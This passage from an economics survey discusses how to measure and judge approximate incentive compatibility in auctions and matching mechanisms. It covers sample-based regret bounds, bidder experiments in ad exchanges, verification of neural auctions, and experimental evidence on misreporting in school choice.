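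$$4Lw + \frac{8k}{N}.$$

The designer doesn't have to check dispersion separately for each true type. A mechanism's allocation depends only on the reports, so the jumps are in the same places whatever the participant's true type is. There are no jumps when the report is fixed and only the true type varies.

In a single-item first-price auction, she doesn't need the grid. Raising a bid within the gap between two neighbouring sampled rival bids increases the payment without winning more often. The best lie is therefore always just above one of the sampled bids, and she can try each of them.

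### How many samples the estimate needs

For any one lie, the average gain over many samples is probably close to the true expected gain. But the designer picks the largest of many averages, so she needs all of them to be accurate at once. The number of samples she needs depends on how flexible the utility functions are, which Balcan and colleagues measure by pseudo-dimension.

The pseudo-dimension $d$ is the largest number of samples that the participant's utility functions can "shatter". Each pair of true type and report defines one such function, which gives the participant's utility on every sample. The functions shatter a set of samples if there is a threshold for each sample such that varying the pair produces every possible pattern of utilities above and below the thresholds.

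For a single-item first-price auction, $d$ is 2. To see why three samples are too many, suppose the threshold for the strongest rival is positive. A bidder whose utility exceeds that threshold must have beaten the strongest rival, so she also beats the two weaker ones and gets the same utility against all three. That utility can be above the first weaker rival's threshold and below the second's only if the first threshold is lower, and the reverse only if it is higher, so she can't produce both patterns. A similar argument applies when the strongest rival's threshold is zero or less.

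The main theorem combines the two sources of error. If the utility functions are $(w,k)$-dispersed with probability at least $1 - \delta$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\gamma \;\le\; \hat\gamma + 4Lw + \frac{8k}{N} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of participants. For a first-price auction with two bidders, $N$ = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the two square-root terms are about 0.0435 and 0.0094, or 0.053 together.

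The grid terms shrink as the grid gets finer. With uniform values and a $w$ of $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.003, an interval of width $2w$ contains over 600 of the 100,000 jumps, and the grid terms come to about 0.07. With a $w$ of 0.0001, probably no interval of width $2w$ contains more than 50 jumps, and the grid terms fall below 0.005. The finer grid has about 10,000 values, so there are about 100 million pairs to check. The true γ is 0.25, so the designer would probably conclude that γ is at most about 0.31.

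Most of the remaining error arises because the method is general. In a first-price auction, an honest bidder's utility is always zero, so the expected gain from a bid depends on the distribution only through the bid's probability of winning. The standard Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in all these probabilities at once by about 0.005 for the same $N$ and δ. With the general theorem, the designer would need more than ten million samples to make the square-root terms that small.

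The next table gives the error bounds for the auctions that Balcan and colleagues studied, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They assume that values have a density of at most κ. The table omits a term $1/(\kappa\sqrt{N})$ from their bounds, which is never larger than the term shown because κ is at least 1 for values between 0 and 1. If values are more concentrated, κ is higher and the designer needs a finer grid.

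| Auction | Error bound |
|---|---|
| First-price, one item | $n/\sqrt{N}$ |
| Second-price with spiteful bidders | $n/\sqrt{N}$ |
| Generalised second-price | $n^{3/2}/\sqrt{N}$ |
| Discriminatory or uniform-price, $m$ units | $nm^2/\sqrt{N}$ |
| First-price with bids on bundles of $\ell$ items | $(n+1)^{2\ell}\sqrt{\ell}/\sqrt{N}$ |

A spiteful bidder dislikes others profiting, so she may overbid in a second-price auction to raise the winner's price. For the generalised second-price auction, the bound holds at once for a whole class of auctions that give bidders different weights. The seller can therefore compare many sets of weights on the same sample and pick one with a low estimate of γ.

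The bound for bundles is of little use beyond a few items. With two bidders, it requires about 1.3 million samples for an error of 0.1 with two items, and 17 billion with four. A greedily built $G$ would need only a few thousand samples for four items, because its error depends on the pseudo-dimension, which grows much more slowly. But the designer would have to build $G$ for types made up of 16 numbers, one for each bundle.

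### Where the samples come from

The theorem requires samples of true types, but a seller usually has only past bids. If the past auctions were truthful, those bids can serve as the samples. Balcan and colleagues suggest, for example, that an advertising exchange could use their method to predict how much bidders would gain from lying if it switched to a first-price auction. If the exchange has been running second-price auctions, its past bids may be roughly honest.

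Bids from a manipulable auction can be misleading. Suppose two bidders with uniform values have learned to bid half their values in a first-price auction. A designer who treats these bids as types will estimate γ at about 1/2 instead of 1/4, because a bidder gains twice as much from lying against a rival who shades his bids as against an honest one.

Even perfect samples can't reveal worst-case ex post regret. Suppose a lie gains 1 against a combination of reports that turns up once in a billion auctions, and gains nothing otherwise. Ex post γ is then 1, but a sample of 100,000 auctions would miss that combination with 99.99% probability. The same combination adds only a billionth to the expected gain, so missing it hardly affects an estimate of the interim γ. Balcan and colleagues therefore leave the ex post and dominant-strategy versions aside. They extend their method to a weaker version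 of γ that also averages over the participant's own type, and for this version the types can be correlated.

### Experiments by bidders

An advertiser usually can't run the auction's code on samples, but she can submit different bids and see what happens. Deng (2020), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments*, writes that modern advertising exchanges use complex black-box auctions that can be difficult to model. An advertiser may pass through several auctions run by different companies before her ad appears.

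*Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) gives an efficient way to do this. It measures the same expected gain as Balcan and colleagues, partly because a yes-or-no test would treat very different auctions alike. In one of the paper's examples, a second-price auction has a reserve price (the lowest price the seller accepts) set at half the highest bid. The winner then pays the second-highest bid or half her own, whichever is larger. With two bidders and uniform values, a bidder with value $v$ does best to bid $0.8v$, which gains her $0.025v^2$ over bidding truthfully. In a first-price auction, she could gain $0.25v^2$, ten times as much.

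In their set-up, the bidder takes part in $n$ auctions per period and divides them at random into $m + 1$ blocks. She bids her true value in one block and tries a different false bid in each of the others. For each block, she records how often she won and what she paid. To choose the next false bids, she computes

$$\text{estimated utility} + \text{margin of error}$$

for every possible bid and picks the $m$ bids with the highest totals. The margin shrinks as she collects more data on a bid. A bid therefore gets another trial if it has done well or if she knows little about it, and she soon stops wasting auctions on bids that have clearly done badly.

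An advertising platform may want to know the largest gain available to any of its clients, whatever their values are. It can estimate this from the same data, because a bid's chance of winning and its price don't depend on the bidder's true value. A bid that wins with probability $g$ and costs $p$ on average is worth $gv - p$ to a bidder with value $v$, so the platform can compute the gain for every hypothetical $v$.

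If there are $|B|$ possible bids, then after $T$ periods the error for a known value is at most of order

$$\frac{|B|}{T}\left(\frac{\ln T}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}\right).$$

For the worst case over all values, $|B| \ln T$ replaces $\ln T$ in both terms. Feng and colleagues define the error as the amount by which the average estimate falls short of the true gain, so the bound does not rule out estimates that are too high. In each period, the estimate is the best result among the $m$ false bids minus the result of the honest bid. Even in a truthful auction, one of several false bids will often beat the honest bid by chance, so an advertiser who finds a small positive gain should repeat the comparison with new auctions.

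Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated generalised second-price auctions with five slots, 20 rivals and 1,000 possible bids. With 1,024 auctions per period, dividing them into eight blocks worked best for a bidder with a known value, and four blocks worked best for the worst case over all values. More blocks let the bidder try more bids at once but make each result noisier. Feng and colleagues also point out that an advertiser can use the same algorithm to find her most profitable bid, which would let her obtain the gain from lying as well as measure it.

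### Reserve prices that depend on past bids

The method of Feng and colleagues assumes that the auctions in every period come from the same distribution, so it can't detect lies that benefit a bidder in later auctions. Deng explains why such lies matter: repeated second-price auctions can earn much less than the best possible revenue, and exchanges have tried to earn more by using past bids to set future reserve prices. Each auction may then be truthful on its own, but an advertiser who bids high now pays more in later auctions.

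*Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018), by Sébastien Lahaie and co-authors, develops tests for this in which a buyer changes some of her bids slightly and looks for an effect on later prices. Many natural versions of the experiment fail. For instance, if she adds a fixed amount to every bid, the seller's best reserve price may fall. Suppose 80% of her bids are 1 and 20% are 10. A reserve of 10 earns the seller 2 per auction on average, and a reserve of 1 earns only 1. If she raises every bid by 2, a reserve of 12 earns 2.4, but a reserve of 3 now earns 3. Her higher bids have lowered the best reserve from 10 to 3, and she might wrongly conclude that bidding high does no harm. The best reserve cannot fall in this way if the distribution of bids satisfies a condition called a monotone hazard rate. If she instead multiplies every bid by the same factor, the best reserve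 always rises by that factor.

Choosing at random which bids to change can also fail. Suppose the seller sets one reserve price per website, using all the buyer's bids there. If the buyer raises a random half of her bids on each website, the raised and unraised bids later face the same reserve, so comparing them doesn't show how raising bids affects the reserve. She would have to raise all her bids on some websites and none on others. But she may not know how the seller groups the bids, and the experiment is inconclusive if she gets the groups wrong.

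*Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, by Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, reports that a buyer can detect at a reasonable cost whether her reserve price depends on her bids. In experiments on real auction data, the tests worked even when the buyer saw only what she paid and not the reserve price. The paper adds that detection becomes harder if the seller limits the reserve for other business reasons, because her bids then have less effect on it. *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) extends this approach to test whether honest bidding is optimal both within each auction and over time. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) offers a measure that also covers both cases, for someone who can simulate the auction.

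### Proving that no large lie exists

All the methods so far work by trying out lies, so they can miss a profitable one. For some of the neural auctions, a better search found regret far higher than first estimated. However, the designer of a neural auction has the complete formula for the allocation and payments, so she can sometimes prove an upper bound on regret.

Many networks consist of nodes that sum their weighted inputs and output the sum or zero, whichever is larger. A binary variable can record which of the two each node outputs. Once these variables are fixed, the network's outputs are a linear function of the bids. Finding a bidder's best lie at a given set of valuations can then be written as a mixed-integer program. A solver tracks the best lie found so far and an upper bound on the gain from any lie. If this bound falls to 0.001, regret at those valuations is at most 0.001,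 even if the solver has not found the best lie.

*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) adapts verification techniques of this kind to RegretNet. The designer has to replace or approximate any part of the network that isn't piecewise linear, and each node doubles the number of combinations of yes-or-no variables. The networks in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* had two hidden layers of 50 nodes, which allows up to $2^{100}$ combinations, although a solver can rule out most of them in large groups. These were single-item auctions, so the solver only had to check that the allocation rule was monotone. Had it found a violation, the designer could have trained the network further on it.

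A proof for one set of valuations doesn't cover the others, so the designer still needs a sample to bound average regret. Suppose regret can't exceed 1, and the solver proves that it is at most 0.001 at each of 1,000 randomly drawn sets of valuations. The designer can then be 95% confident that regret exceeds 0.001 in at most 0.3% of cases, and therefore that average regret is at most about 0.001 + 0.003 = 0.004. With 100,000 sets, the bound would fall to about 0.00103, but the solver would have to produce a hundred times as many proofs.

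### Distance from a truthful rule

Someone who can only submit bids can't prove that a mechanism is exactly truthful without trying nearly every combination of bids, because a single violation could be anywhere. In *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, Milionis and Pires (2026) therefore require a test only to accept every truthful mechanism and to reject, with probability at least 2/3, every mechanism that is far from truthful. A mechanism is far from truthful if making it truthful would require changing its outcome for at least a fraction η of all possible sets of bids.

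When each type is a single number, Myerson's lemma implies that an allocation rule can be truthful only if it is monotone. A tester can check for this by picking a participant at random, fixing random bids for everyone else, and trying two bids for that participant. It rejects the mechanism if the higher bid gets her less. With $n$ participants and $m + 1$ possible bids each, about $n\log(m)/\eta$ repetitions are enough. For ten participants and $\eta = 1\%$, that is a few thousand, ignoring constants.

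The number of trials has to grow with $n$ because the fault may affect only one participant. Suppose each participant can bid high or low, and bidding high helps every participant except one, who wins only if she bids low. This rule is wrong for half of all sets of bids, but changing anyone else's bid doesn't reveal the fault. Milionis and Pires proved that no test can use appreciably fewer than $n/\eta$ trials, even if it chooses each trial based on earlier results. They also extend the test to payments. One version uses close to the minimum number of trials but may take exponential time to compute, while a faster version needs more trials.

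A mechanism can pass this test and still have a large γ. Suppose a buyer can bid any whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,000 for an item. She gets it for 500 dollars if she bids at least 500, except that a bid of exactly 777 gets it for free. Changing this one price would make the mechanism truthful, so its distance from truthfulness is only 1/1,001. But a buyer who values the item at 1,000 dollars can gain 500 dollars by bidding 777, and nearly every other buyer can gain from the same lie.

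Conversely, a mechanism can have a tiny γ and still be far from truthful. If the seller instead charges 500 dollars for even winning bids and 500.01 for odd ones, no buyer can gain more than a cent by lying, but she would have to change the price for about a quarter of all possible bids to make the mechanism truthful.

Milionis and Pires leave open how to test for a small γ. No test that uses only a few bids works in the worst case. Someone who tries 50 of the 1,001 possible bids in the first example has a 5% chance of finding the free item.

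## Deciding how small γ must be

Once a designer has an estimate of γ, she must still judge whether people will report honestly. Schummer assumes that they will if the gain from lying is small, because lying has drawbacks.

### What a lie costs

A participant who lies may have to pay for information about the others, work out which lie is best, or put up with guilt. Lubin and Parkes combine these into a single cost $C$ and call a mechanism approximately strategyproof with respect to $C$ if γ is at most $C$.

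The right version of γ for this comparison depends on what $C$ includes. In the first-price auction with two bidders, γ is 1 for a bidder who knows her rival's bid and 1/4 for one who knows only the distribution. The figure of 1 matters only if spying on the rival is easy. A bidder can pursue the gain of 1/4 without spying, so the designer should compare it with the effort of working out the lie and the guilt of telling it.

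Lying can also be risky when an agent doesn't know the other reports. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, point out that most manipulations would leave the liar worse off under some reports by the others. Under the Boston rule, for example, a student who ranks her second choice first may miss a place at her favourite school. But a bidder in a first-price auction risks nothing by bidding below her value, because an honest bid always leaves her with zero profit.

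Some researchers have tried to deter lying by looking for mechanisms in which a profitable lie is NP-hard to find. NP-hardness guarantees difficulty only in the worst case. Lubin and Parkes note that many voting rules turned out to be easy to manipulate, and that even random misreports succeed fairly often when voters' preferences are random.

Guilt deters many people from lying. In the usual experiment, people roll a die in private and receive, say, 50 dollars if they report a six and nothing otherwise. Anyone could claim a six without being caught, yet many don't. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that designers use this aversion to lying, and add messages to the mechanism to make misreporting less attractive to people who don't share the aversion.

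### Many small gains, one large loss

Even if $C$ is above γ when everyone else is honest, it may not be once others start to lie. Suppose $n$ bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. If the others are honest, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b^{n-1}$, so a bidder with value $v$ expects to gain $b^{n-1}(v - b)$. Her best bid is $\frac{n-1}{n}v$. The gain is largest for a bidder with value 1:

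$$\gamma = \frac{(n-1)^{n-1}}{n^n}.$$

In equilibrium, every bidder shades by the fraction $1/n$. When the others shade, a bidder's chance of winning rises by the same factor for every bid in the relevant range, so her best bid doesn't change.

| Bidders | γ | Shading | Revenue if all are honest | Revenue in equilibrium | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
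| 10 | 0.039 | 10% | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 1% | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.0099 |

The seller's loss exceeds γ in every row, and the ratio of the loss to γ approaches $e$ (about 2.7) as $n$ grows. If values run up to a million dollars and there are ten bidders, a bidder who lies alone gains at most about 39,000 dollars, but the seller loses about 91,000 dollars when all ten lie.

A lie can also be much larger than the gain from it. With ten bidders, one whose value is 0.8 does best to bid 0.72, understating the value by 0.08 for an expected gain of 0.004.

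Lying also becomes more attractive when others lie. A bidder with value 1 gains 0.039 by shading if the other nine are honest, but 0.1 if they shade too. If lying costs her 0.05, she will be honest only as long as she expects the others to be. So γ limits what one person can gain by lying on her own, but not how many people will lie or how their lies will affect the outcome. Kothari and colleagues acknowledged this limitation when discussing the efficiency of their auction.

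### Judging the outcome instead of the reports

The equilibrium revenue of 0.818 is the same as a second-price auction would earn from the same ten bidders, so a seller who expected 0.909 still earns no less than she would have from the truthful auction. Joan Feigenbaum and Scott Shenker suggested in 2002 that designers look for mechanisms with this kind of "tolerable manipulability", meaning mechanisms that perform acceptably even when people manipulate them.

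Zou, Gujar and Parkes (2010) developed the idea in *Tolerable Manipulability in Dynamic Assignment without Money* for people who arrive one at a time and each need one item, such as a seat in a shared car. Under mild conditions, the only deterministic strategyproof rule lets each arrival take her favourite remaining item. This can waste popular items on people who would have been nearly as happy with something else. Their alternative, the scoring rule, gives each arrival the item she ranks highest relative to its average rank in the population.

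Suppose nearly everyone ranks three items in the order A, B, C, but the first arrival ranks them A, C, B. The scoring rule gives her C, her second choice, because others rank it about third on average. The next two people get A and B, so the average rank is (2 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.67. Under the strategyproof rule, the three would get A, B and C in turn, for an average of 2. But the first arrival can get A from the scoring rule by reporting the common order A, B, C, which also makes the average 2.

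In simulations with ten people, the scoring rule did 10% better than the strategyproof one when everyone was honest and 5% better when half of them manipulated it. If everyone manipulates it optimally, it produces the same outcomes as the strategyproof rule. The designer can rely on this prediction more than on most equilibrium predictions, because each person's best lie doesn't depend on what the others do.

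Lubin and Parkes object that such mechanisms are unfair to honest participants, who do worse than the liars. Partial honesty can also harm the outcome, depending on what the designer wants. In the ten-bidder auction, each honest bidder can only raise the seller's revenue, and the others still do best to shade their bids by a tenth. But a bidder with a value of 0.90 who bids 0.81 loses to an honest bidder with a value of 0.85. The item then goes to the bidder who values it less, which wouldn't have happened if both had been honest or both had shaded. The auction is therefore tolerably manipulable for a seller who wants revenue, but less clearly so for a government that wants surplus.

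In most mechanisms, a participant's best lie depends on how the others lie, so the designer has to work out an equilibrium, as Bünz and colleagues did for core-selecting auctions. This requires a distribution of values that the participants know. Lubin and Parkes describe a less demanding approach called set-Nash equilibrium. The designer specifies a set of plausible reports for each type, such that any participant who expects the others to stay within their sets has a best report within her own. The designer then checks that every combination of these reports leads to an acceptable outcome. This avoids having to predict which combination will occur, but the sets may be so large that some combinations fail the check.

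### Tolerances that shrink with the lie

Another remedy is to tighten the definition. Song (2022), in *Approximate Bayesian Implementation and Exact Maxmin Implementation*, observes that an ordinary tolerance puts no restriction on how a mechanism treats similar types. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that a bidder who reports $s$ wins an item, given that the others are honest. If neither of two types $s < t$ can gain more than γ by posing as the other, adding the two inequalities gives

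$$P(t) \;\ge\; P(s) - \frac{2\gamma}{t - s}.$$

With a γ of 0.01, a bidder who values the item at 0.50 could win for certain while one who values it at 0.51 never wins. Exact incentive compatibility would rule this out, because it requires $P(t) \ge P(s)$ whenever $t > s$, where $P(t)$ is the probability that a bidder with value $t$ wins.

Song therefore proposes approximate local incentive compatibility, under which the gain from any lie is at most a small number $c$ times the size of the lie:

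$$\text{gain from reporting } t \text{ instead of } s \;\le\; c\,|t - s|.$$

The last term of the earlier inequality then becomes $2c$. If $c$ is 0.01, a higher value can lower a bidder's chance of winning by at most two percentage points. If types lie between 0 and 1, the condition also implies that γ is at most $c$.

The first-price auction fails this test however many bidders it has. With ten bidders, a bidder with value 1 who lowers her bid by 0.01 gains 0.0091, which is 91% of the size of the lie. The ratio approaches 100% as the lie gets smaller. But Song shows that a large market in which buyers and sellers all trade at a market-clearing price passes it with a small $c$.

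The choice between the two definitions depends on why people are honest. An ordinary γ suits a fixed cost of lying, such as a consultant's fee. The local version suits a deterrent that grows with the size of the lie, as guilt may. Song adds that people may also be honest because they are unsure about the distribution of the others' types and judge each report by its expected payoff under the worst distribution they consider possible.

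Such pessimism can make honesty exactly optimal if the payments insure honest participants. Suppose the winner of an item pays her reported value, and every bidder receives a reward that depends only on her own report. An honest bidder then gets the same utility whether she wins or loses, so uncertainty about the others doesn't affect her. A bidder who values the item at 0.8 but reports 0.7 gets the reward for 0.7, plus 0.1 if she wins. If she thinks she will win with probability 0.60, the chance of the extra 0.1 is worth 0.060 to her. If she fears the probability could be as low as 0.55, she values that chance at only 0.055. Her doubts reduce the appeal of the lie by 0.005, which is 0.05 times the size of the lie (0.1), so they cancel any incentive to tell it that $c = 0.05$ would allow.

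Song proves that, under some regularity conditions, payments can make an allocation rule approximately locally incentive compatible for people who know the distribution if and only if payments can make it exactly incentive compatible for people who are slightly uncertain about it. If the designer and the participants start from the same distribution, her expected revenue is the same in both cases. The designer may have to replace the original payments with ones that insure honest reports, so slightly uncertain people won't necessarily be honest in a mechanism that is only approximately truthful.

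### Do people lie less when they gain less?

Evidence from markets supports part of Schummer's assumption. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) compared power companies' bids in the Texas electricity spot market with the bids that would have maximised their profits. Companies with large stakes bid close to the optimum, but small ones did not. The small companies didn't bid honestly either. Their supply schedules were steeper than the profit-maximising ones, so they probably overstated their costs by more than was profitable. People who don't find it worthwhile to look for the most profitable lie may therefore still tell a less profitable one. According to a working-paper version, the small companies moved closer to the optimum over time, and their bidding contributed to inefficient production.

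Auctions of several identical items provide a more direct test. Under a uniform price, a bidder who wants two units can bid low on the second to reduce what she pays for the first. List and Lucking-Reiley, in *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions*, tested for this by selling nearly 10,000 dollars' worth of sports cards in auctions with two bidders and two units. Engelbrecht-Wiggans, List and Reiley (2006), in *Demand Reduction in Multi-Unit Auctions with Varying Numbers of Bidders*, then varied the number of bidders. In their model, bidders underbid considerably no matter how many of them there are, although honest bidding would earn almost as much. In field auctions of dozens of Cal Ripken Jr. baseball cards, underbidding on the second unit became much smaller and harder to detect as bidders were added, according to a 2004 version of the study. Bidders who ignore small gains would be expected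 to behave this way. But in the model, underbidding also falls as bidders are added even if they pursue every gain, so the experiment can't show whether bidders ignore small gains.

School choice experiments are less encouraging. Researchers have repeatedly found that people misreport much more under the Boston rule, where lying often helps, than under deferred acceptance, where it never does. The difference seems to disappear when lying gains little under one rule and nothing under the other. The rank-minimising rule, which minimises the sum of the assigned schools' positions in students' lists, can be manipulated. *The cost of strategy-proofness in school choice* (2022) nevertheless assumed that students would report honestly under it, because lying would improve a student's place by less than two ranks in its data and could backfire. The paper called for an experiment to test this assumption.

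In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) ran an experiment with 324 parents, who could earn 55 pounds by getting their top school. They also tested a modified version of deferred acceptance that sets aside some of the schools' priorities to improve efficiency.

| Rule | Exactly strategyproof | Honest parents | Average rank of assigned school |
|---|---|---|---|
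| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 26% | 2.84 |
| Modified deferred acceptance | No | 29% | 2.74 |
| Rank-minimising | No | 23% | 2.35 |

The differences in honesty are not statistically significant. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the low rates, since 88% of participants passed a quiz on the rules. Only 6% of lies helped the participant who told them under the rank-minimising rule, and none did under the other two. But honesty rates in earlier experiments with deferred acceptance ranged from 16% to over 90%, and in one earlier study honesty was more common under the modified version than under the original (67% against 44%).

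A γ of zero therefore doesn't guarantee honest reports, and a small γ may not make honest reports rarer. For instance, people may dislike being turned down by a school they ranked first, and γ doesn't account for that. Deferred acceptance, the exact rule, still had an advantage, because most lies under it didn't change anyone's assignment, while lies under the other rules more often harmed the people who told them. The rank-minimising rule kept its advantage in average rank despite the lying, but under it half of the students lost a place they wanted to someone with lower priority.

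Pointless misreports also occur when much more is at stake. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) reports that 11% of Hungarian college applicants passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these mistakes affected the outcome, costing the applicant 6,600 dollars on average, which works out to roughly 800 to 1,200 dollars across all the mistakes. Such mistakes seem to be more common when their expected cost is lower, and an earlier version of the paper reports that they quadrupled after a reform made waivers harder to get in some programmes. So what an agent loses by misreporting may matter as much as what it can gain. This supports Nissim and colleagues' objection to mechanisms in which every report is nearly as good as the truth.

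Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, found that most mistakes in Australian college admissions did not affect the applicant's outcome. They propose an equilibrium concept that allows for such mistakes. When colleges rank applicants strictly and the mechanism is strategyproof, applicants in such an equilibrium may misreport their preferences, but the outcome still approaches a stable matching as the market grows. That may be enough for a designer who mainly wants a stable matching.

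### A checklist for the designer

- Express γ in units that mean something to the person who might lie. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (2026), which concerns scheduling traffic, divides the gain by the average cost that a vehicle already bears. In an auction, use the bidder's own expected profit, not total surplus.
- Choose between ex post regret and the interim gain according to what participants can find out about the other reports, and check whether a lie could leave them worse off.
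- Multiply γ by the number of times a participant can use the same lie. A gain of one cent per auction is worth 1,000 dollars a day to an advertiser in 100,000 daily auctions, and she has to find the lie only once. Check separately whether today's report affects tomorrow's prices.
- Test joint lies, which γ doesn't cover even when it is zero. In the earlier VCG licence sale, the false-name bids that won both licences for nothing would work just as well for two separate companies acting together.
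- Assume that automated bidders will find small gains. A program can try thousands of bids at almost no cost, as Feng and colleagues' algorithm does, and guilt won't stop it. For these participants, set $C$ close to zero.
- Work out what happens if many people lie at once, with an equilibrium calculation where possible and a simulation otherwise. Include cases in which only some participants lie, and compare the results with those of the best exactly truthful alternative. If the mechanism does worse than that alternative, a small γ is a poor reason to choose it.
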